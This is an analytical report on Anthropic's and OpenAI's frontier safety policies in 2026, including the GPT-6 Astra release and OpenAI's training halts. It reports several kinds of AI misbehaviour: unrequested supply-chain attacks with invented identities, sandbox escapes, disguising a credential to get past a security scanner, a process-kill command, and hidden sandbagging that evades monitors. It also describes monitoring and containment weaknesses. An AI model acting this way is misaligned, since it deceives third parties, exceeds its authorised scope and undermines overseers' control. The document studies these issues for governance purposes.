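A model reaches another threshold, AI R&D-4, when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on those judgements alone.

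Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates the company's plans for itself, which apply regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for all leading developers. The recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a given kind of catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic's plans for itself are usually more modest, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

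Two new kinds of document support the plans. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. In April, Anthropic said it had met two of them, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and by completing an internal study of its data-retention rules.

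Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the company's models, the threats it considers, its safeguards and the risk that remains. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide on deployment. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report too. Earlier versions of the policy only required the two officers to inform those bodies. An outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment, so a decision may come before the review.

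The earlier versions promised that Anthropic would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops this promise on the grounds that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

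Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to models past the threshold for automated research. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

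These conditions in the new text release Anthropic from the duty to delay when it is uncertain about competitors. This reverses the burden of proof that applied to Opus 4 in May 2025, when Anthropic had to add safeguards because it was uncertain about the model. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence about all of them will be rare, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds.

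In 2023, a footnote in the policy said that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, because Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. By March 2025, a footnote in version 2.1 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0 turned the exception in version 2.1 into the policy's general rule.

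Some reactions were partly favorable. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the continued use of ASL-3 protections and the recommendation that security should guard even against a company's own chief executive. He accepts, with reservations about this case, that a company's plans can differ from its advice to everyone. The more basic objection is that every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, nobody stops, even if each would prefer that everyone did. The original promise was valuable mainly for times when keeping it would require a sacrifice, and Anthropic gave it up before such a time came.

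The best defence of dropping the promise is that a company should not keep a promise on paper that it expects to break. If it withdraws the promise early and publicly, governments at least know that they cannot rely on it. Anthropic also now says that third parties should decide which safety arguments are adequate. Whether a pause by one company would raise the total risk depends on facts that the policy does not establish, including how much useful safety research needs the latest model and whether competitors would slow down or speed up in response. If most of that research could continue on existing models, the case for dropping the promise would be much weaker.

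### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026. On 13 November, the company's list still gave version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, tests at set intervals, promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Levels become sets of safeguards; a written case replaces fixed tests |
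| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Higher thresholds; end of the promise to define the next level's tests |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | All sophisticated insiders outside the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Roadmaps and Risk Reports; end of the unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
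| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for reports on single models |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

The changes to the threshold for automated research matter most, because both the remaining duties to delay and the compulsory outside review depend on that threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, making two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled speed would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year.

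In version 3.4, Anthropic settled a case that had caused internal discussion. The threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress decline so much that the overall pace stays the same. The company reasons that such a trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This is consistent with the threshold's purpose, but it means that a model could do a large part of the company's research without triggering the stricter rules. METR's later assessment of how much AI has sped up that research is therefore directly relevant to this gate.

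Version 3.4 also requires at least 200 employees to see the full text of a Risk Report, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance saw it. The rest of those staff receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public version must show where Anthropic has removed material. A report may now describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 used the full 30 days, describing its position as of 15 July.

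### The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic labels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people, in a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one.

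In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. For CB-1, the policy still works much as it did for Opus 4. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. It also expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry continuously, but does not guarantee this because attackers adapt.

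If Anthropic found that a model had reached CB-2, it would extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them. It recommends stronger measures for the industry as a whole, including security roughly at the fourth level of a scale by the research organisation RAND, and safeguards that even a well-resourced team could not reliably defeat. Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 does not include a promise to withhold a model until it has met that higher standard.

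Anthropic can still choose to withhold a model, as it did in 2026 when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release. Version 3.1 of the policy had already stated that the company could pause development or deployment whenever it thought this appropriate. However, the policy does not state what a developer must show before giving more people access to a restricted model. If Anthropic makes a model public that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The company must therefore explain its decision, but the policy sets no fixed result that the model must achieve, and the company's own officers decide whether the case is strong enough.

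## GPT-6 Astra: a limited release, and a successor that was withheld

On paper, OpenAI has a stricter rule than any left in Anthropic's policy. If one of its models reaches the highest capability threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might have crossed that threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers four weeks later.

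### The Preparedness Framework

The rule comes from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of the catastrophes in Anthropic's first policy. It reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

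In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

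Models rated High need security controls during development. In biology and cybersecurity, they also need safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers them to customers, and a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. Models rated Critical need safeguards throughout development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release them. Until the company has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

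OpenAI first runs automated tests, using scores set in advance to suggest when a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them. The board can reverse his decision. Employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise in the Framework to give the public one.

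Safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". An appendix to the framework lists possible evidence, such as how often red teams succeed, but OpenAI calls the list illustrative and wrote it only for High models.

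OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Unlike Anthropic's duty to delay, OpenAI's duties therefore stay in force when it is unsure what its competitors are doing. However, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models in every ordinary decision about safeguards, which could have some of the same effect without an announcement.

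The second version also said that OpenAI expected to update the Framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Framework to cover training and deployment together. Two weeks later it declared Astra Critical under the existing definition. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest, so OpenAI seems to have reached the Critical level without first making the update it had expected to make. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, but this did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as still "the foundation" of its approach.

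### From first doubt to release

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights.

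Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it had determined whether its model had reached the relevant capability threshold. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI also followed its rule on halting development. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the rule did not yet apply, because it had not determined that Astra was Critical, or that its new requirements supplied the missing security standard for Critical models. But the Framework lists required security practices only for High models, so outsiders had no published Critical standard for checking the work that continued.

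On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. Besides benchmark results, the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites expert-led tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket, reports that the experts could supervise Astra but not suggest ideas. Astra's first browser attack took 29 hours, on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours.

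The outside evidence was weaker. Irregular, a security laboratory, found Astra much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the stricter classification, which seems right, since Astra's failure in these tests does not cancel its success in others.

The release began on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme received the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, and a wider group of defenders were to get access later. The version for everyone else would review and patch code but, Gooding reports, refused to write even proof-of-concept exploits.

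The lasting limit therefore restricted what customers could do with Astra more than who could use it. Such a limit is only as effective as the refusals, classifiers and account checks that enforce it, and these also stop some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

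### The conditions for release

OpenAI set out to prevent severe cyber harm both from malicious users directing the model to carry out attacks and from the model taking harmful action that nobody had authorised. The table combines the conditions in *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) with results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Condition | OpenAI's evidence | Outside check |
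|---|---|---|
| Malicious users cannot get help with advanced attacks | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests; Sol refused 59% | OpenAI mentions outside red-teaming |
| Astra stays within its authorised scope | It never attacked planted targets; Sol did so in more than half of the tests | The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested related behaviour |
| Monitors detect and stop unauthorised actions | Monitoring covers all use of tools, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol | The UK institute tested what Astra can do without written reasoning |
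| Unreleased copies of Astra are secure | A list of measures, including encryption and isolation, without test results | Neither announcement names one |
| Astra passes an alignment evaluation before internal use | OpenAI says that a failure blocks use, but gives no pass mark | Neither announcement names one |

The Framework tells staff to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The two announcements give results but not the thresholds, so they show that Astra refuses more often than Sol but not whether OpenAI required 90% or 99%. The comparison with Sol also has limited value. Astra can do more damage when a safeguard fails, so its safeguards must fail less often to keep the risk the same.

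A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. If each attempt had that chance of success independently, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the refusal rate measures only the model's own refusals, before classifiers and account bans take effect. The system card includes a better test of resistance to repeated attempts, in which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed budget. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

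The test with planted targets followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted a second target in the surrounding software, which a model could reach only by attacking something outside its task. Astra never tried to reach it. The test covered only two planted services, and on 9 September OpenAI amended the card to stress that the result did not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

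### The UK institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra with a similar temptation. Astra had to solve difficult cybersecurity challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Everything was simulated, and other AI models supplied the replies from websites and tools.

In some runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) without being asked to. It invented identities to deceive the maintainers of an open-source project, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. According to the system card, such behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after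 receiving only automated messages.

OpenAI had these figures before the release. They are in the card it published on 3 September, and the card's list of later changes includes no addition to AISI's results. Gooding's article, which quotes both figures, was online by 8 September, a day before the first listed change.

AISI published further results on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. It is unclear whether OpenAI had these figures by 3 September. According to the card, AISI was still running follow-up experiments, so the figures may come from a later round, and the difference between 12% and 29.2% doesn't show that Astra became worse.

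The comparison with Sol is more troubling, because it reverses the order OpenAI found in its own tests. The reason may be a difference in skill. If the 29.2% counts only completed attacks, a weaker model that tried just as often would score lower. Alternatively, OpenAI's training, which penalised cheating across many tasks, may have taught Astra to avoid certain kinds of cheating without teaching it to respect the limits of a task in general. On either explanation, Astra's perfect score with the planted targets was a poor predictor of its behaviour in a closely related situation.

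AISI tested the model with the classifiers off, which removed one of the protections that customers' versions have. This is still the right test for a layered defence, since it shows how much depends on the classifiers. A more serious objection is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only in settings it has identified as simulated, the result is much less alarming.

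AISI acknowledges this, but notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. AISI has also had incidents in its own testing. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Astra took none of these actions, but they make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as limited to simulations.

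Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. It recorded low rates of misbehaviour, but in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction. The Framework provides for outside capability tests only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and they are "available and feasible", and it sets no minimum time for them.

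### A weaker second layer

OpenAI relies on monitors as a second layer of defence in case Astra's training fails to keep it within bounds. The monitors read Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But Astra's monitorability, meaning how well such tools can detect what it is doing and why, is substantially lower than that of earlier models. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and can do much more without writing any reasoning.

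The worst results came when OpenAI told Astra to hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test. Monitors that read its reasoning then caught less than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another, according to Gooding. An instruction to hide is an extreme condition, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals secret reasoning in innocent-looking text. Even so, a model that can underperform unnoticed could appear to fall short of one of the Framework's capability thresholds. This didn't prevent OpenAI from classifying Astra in cybersecurity, where it did well enough to count as Critical, but the concern still applies to the tests it has to undergo in biology and self-improvement.

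The decline also weakens some of the evidence about the first layer. OpenAI had Astra and Sol redo parts of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models, and an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this test by judging the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the test before release and the monitor after release could miss the same misbehaviour. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check doesn't exclude cases where a model suspected a test but didn't mention it.

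OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model's own alignment is the main protection and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. This position is coherent, but it makes the release depend heavily on the alignment tests, where AISI's findings were least favourable.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, in part for staying within its authorised scope.

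On this account, a failed alignment test stopped a public release, although the Framework did not clearly require that outcome. Under the Framework, OpenAI needs at least one argument, for each route to harm, that a model will not cause severe harm by itself. It can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that human and AI oversight will catch it when it doesn't, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. OpenAI could have claimed that monitoring and restricted permissions made up for GPT-6.1's failure, but it apparently chose not to. Another chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from competitors, could decide differently under the same policy.

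The Framework also produces much more evidence about models that pass than about models that fail. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for "major deployments". A withheld model is not deployed, so OpenAI need not disclose which test it failed, by how much, or what result would have passed. At Vogtle, the NRC's inspection reports described the cable errors in detail while the reactor was still waiting for permission to load fuel. Without similar reports on GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether it behaved worse than Astra or whether OpenAI had raised the standard. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for independent verification.

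On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The Framework lets a new release rely on existing safeguards, but requires a reassessment if a significant change in how people use a model makes the earlier reports unsuitable. Always-on agents seem likely to involve such a change.

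OpenAI also revised some of its alignment tests in September and ran Astra on the new versions so that readers could compare it with later models. It built two of Astra's tests after the model's training had ended. Such tests matter even more after a model has failed. If OpenAI trains a successor to avoid GPT-6.1's mistakes, it will need tests built after that training to make sure the successor doesn't pass from memory.

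## OpenAI's checks on internal use and on training

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but it still hopes to put the same base model through further RL and build later models from it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from Astra: it was less honest about its own actions and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A release gate does not control further training or what a model does when staff use it. OpenAI introduced many of its checks on training and internal use during 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

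### A model that misbehaved in internal use

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, the model did things that the existing deployment evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes two cases.

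In the first, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for software. The model followed the contest's rules. Its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result.

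In the second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential and openly explained that it did so to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked actions one at a time could allow the whole sequence.

Short tests often miss such behaviour. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying something forbidden at each action, independently of the others, a test of 50 actions would reveal this about 5% of the time, but in a session of 2,000 actions the model would do it at least once about 86% of the time. This calculation understates the problem with a persistent model, which keeps trying after the first obstacle.

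OpenAI withdrew access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, by 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

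This was a working gate, since OpenAI stopped using the model, changed it, and tested it again before restoring access. The pass criterion is less clear, because OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed, what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught, or what share would have been enough. The replays also started from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they were a weak test for new ones.

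One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it took effect. If OpenAI rated this case as minor because nothing happened, the rating reflected luck as well as the model's judgement. Commenting on OpenAI's later guidelines, Mowshowitz argues that an attempt should count as an incident even if something prevents it from succeeding, which seems the better rule for a test of the model itself.

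### Limited use as a test stage

OpenAI argues that limited, monitored use is a necessary test because no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour and test conditions never match real use exactly. A developer should therefore start with a few users, watch closely, stay able to withdraw the model, and use the failures it sees to improve its tests before it widens access. The long-horizon model supports this argument, because a small group of staff found failures that the earlier tests had missed, before any customer could encounter them. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this set back its own research somewhat.

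The approach resembles power ascension at Vogtle, but running a reactor at low power physically limits the damage it can do, while restricting access to a model does not make it less capable. Restricting access reduces the number of people who might misuse the model and the chances for something to go wrong, but the model may still be able to cause serious harm by itself in a single session.

The main objection is that the harm may happen during the test. OpenAI quickly closed the long-horizon model's submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced while another company was evaluating that model. Little harm resulted, because the leaked material was only a useful training method, but OpenAI could not take it back, and it could not have taken back stolen weights or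 malicious code either.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before leaving the company, makes a similar argument in an essay for the Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously, and he wants laboratories to have redundant protections like those of nuclear plants and busy airports.

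This worry has a plausible mechanism, similar to the one that Knight and Leveson suggested for software. Repairs remove the failures that staff and monitors notice, so the failures that remain are increasingly the ones they don't notice. The safety of OpenAI's approach therefore depends largely on dangerous behaviour first appearing in a mild and visible form. It did with the long-horizon model, but one case cannot show that it usually will. Before limited use begins, a developer needs separate evidence that the worst likely failure at that stage would be small enough to repair.

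### The halts of August and September

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents mainly to a research model for internal use only. Tests required only before release would not have covered that model.

OpenAI's written policies gave less attention to training and internal use than to external deployment. Apart from security controls, the Preparedness Framework required few safeguards during development unless a model was Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covered externally deployed models, but covered internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. In September, OpenAI described a more general commitment to slow or stop work whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and cited its response to the Hugging Face incident as an example.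 This commitment resembles a gate, but it specifies no test, so management decides when it applies.

On 20 July, the day it published its account of the long-horizon model, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI then reviewed each type of work before letting that work resume.

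On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

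While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. This is a sensible way to get evidence at lower risk, but it works only if behaviour in a small run predicts behaviour in a large one. OpenAI later cited "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a difficulty in making rigorous safety arguments. The August announcement did not specify what the smaller runs had to show or who would decide whether they had shown it.

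It did contain one rule with a clear default. If monitoring produces a highest-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a false alarm can delay work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

In September, despite the August repairs, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI responded with a wider halt, covering both training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed RL and internal use on 1 October, eleven days later.

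The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's evidence for resuming. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

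That statement could be true even if there were a route that took a lot of effort, or an easy route that monitors would notice. This may be a reasonable standard for a layered defence, provided that OpenAI chose it before seeing the results.

The result also holds only for a limited time. Strong models make a good red team because the question is whether models of that strength can escape. But RL is supposed to make a model more capable, so during training a model may become more capable than the red team that tested its containment. OpenAI therefore needs to repeat the test during a long run, and it said in November that it now tests its containment continuously.

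OpenAI published its detailed account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed, so the public could examine the decision only afterwards. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised activity by its agents.

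### How a safety case works

OpenAI wants the evidence for continuing a training run to be presented as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training and fine-tuning.

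In a small invented example of such an argument, the top claim is that a model has less than a 0.5% chance of seriously harming anyone outside the company during an RL run. Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm | Tests of earlier versions; a review of what training rewards | Earlier versions repeatedly ignore the limits of their tasks |
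| Containment: an attempt would probably fail | Red teams try to escape | A red team reaches the internet |
| Monitoring: staff would stop an attempt that got through | Staff plant examples of misbehaviour and time the response | Monitors miss more than the agreed share |

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that the model makes a serious attempt, a 10% chance that containment then fails, and a 20% chance that monitoring fails as well. The chance of serious harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, which is below the 0.5% limit, so the run may continue. If a red team then escapes in a way that the model could copy, the containment sub-claim fails, and the developer should assume that any attempt would get past containment. The risk rises to 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, which is four times the limit. The top claim is no longer supported, even though the other two sub-claims still hold, and the run must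 stop until the developer repairs and retests the containment or greatly strengthens the rest of the case.

If the same flaw also hid the agent from the monitors, the risk would rise to 10%. A reviewer therefore has to assess how strong each sub-claim is and which ones could fail together.

Sub-claims can also depend on one another for their evidence. In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the assessment's four claims: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the fourth claim is false, the second and third lose much of their support, because a model could have subverted the tests or its internal work without anyone noticing.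 The first claim depends less on the fourth, because Apollo can also examine the training data directly.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September, during the second halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier RL run. The longer-term goal was for this documentation to amount to a full, rigorous safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes.

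The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should ensure that training does not reward cheating, test their containment by attacking it, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. An urgent alert should be able to pause a run automatically. An automatic pause would be safer than the August rule, under which an agent might continue for half an hour while staff investigated.

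The guidelines also call for "blocking thresholds" on how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The choice of number would matter. At the high settings that Apollo tested, a 20% threshold would have blocked Astra because of how often it mentioned being tested, but a 60% threshold would not have.

According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines leave OpenAI's own leaders to judge the case, listing the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as approvers. The guidelines also call for written dissents before a run, as a "pre-mortem" in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. Mowshowitz would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the decision did not rest with one level of management.

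None of these approvers would meet IEEE 1012's standard of independence from the developer. A reorganisation in July also brought research and safety closer together. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the safety teams would answer to a vice president in charge of both. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in important decisions. That is an advantage, but the vice president would also have an interest in the research that refusing approval would delay.

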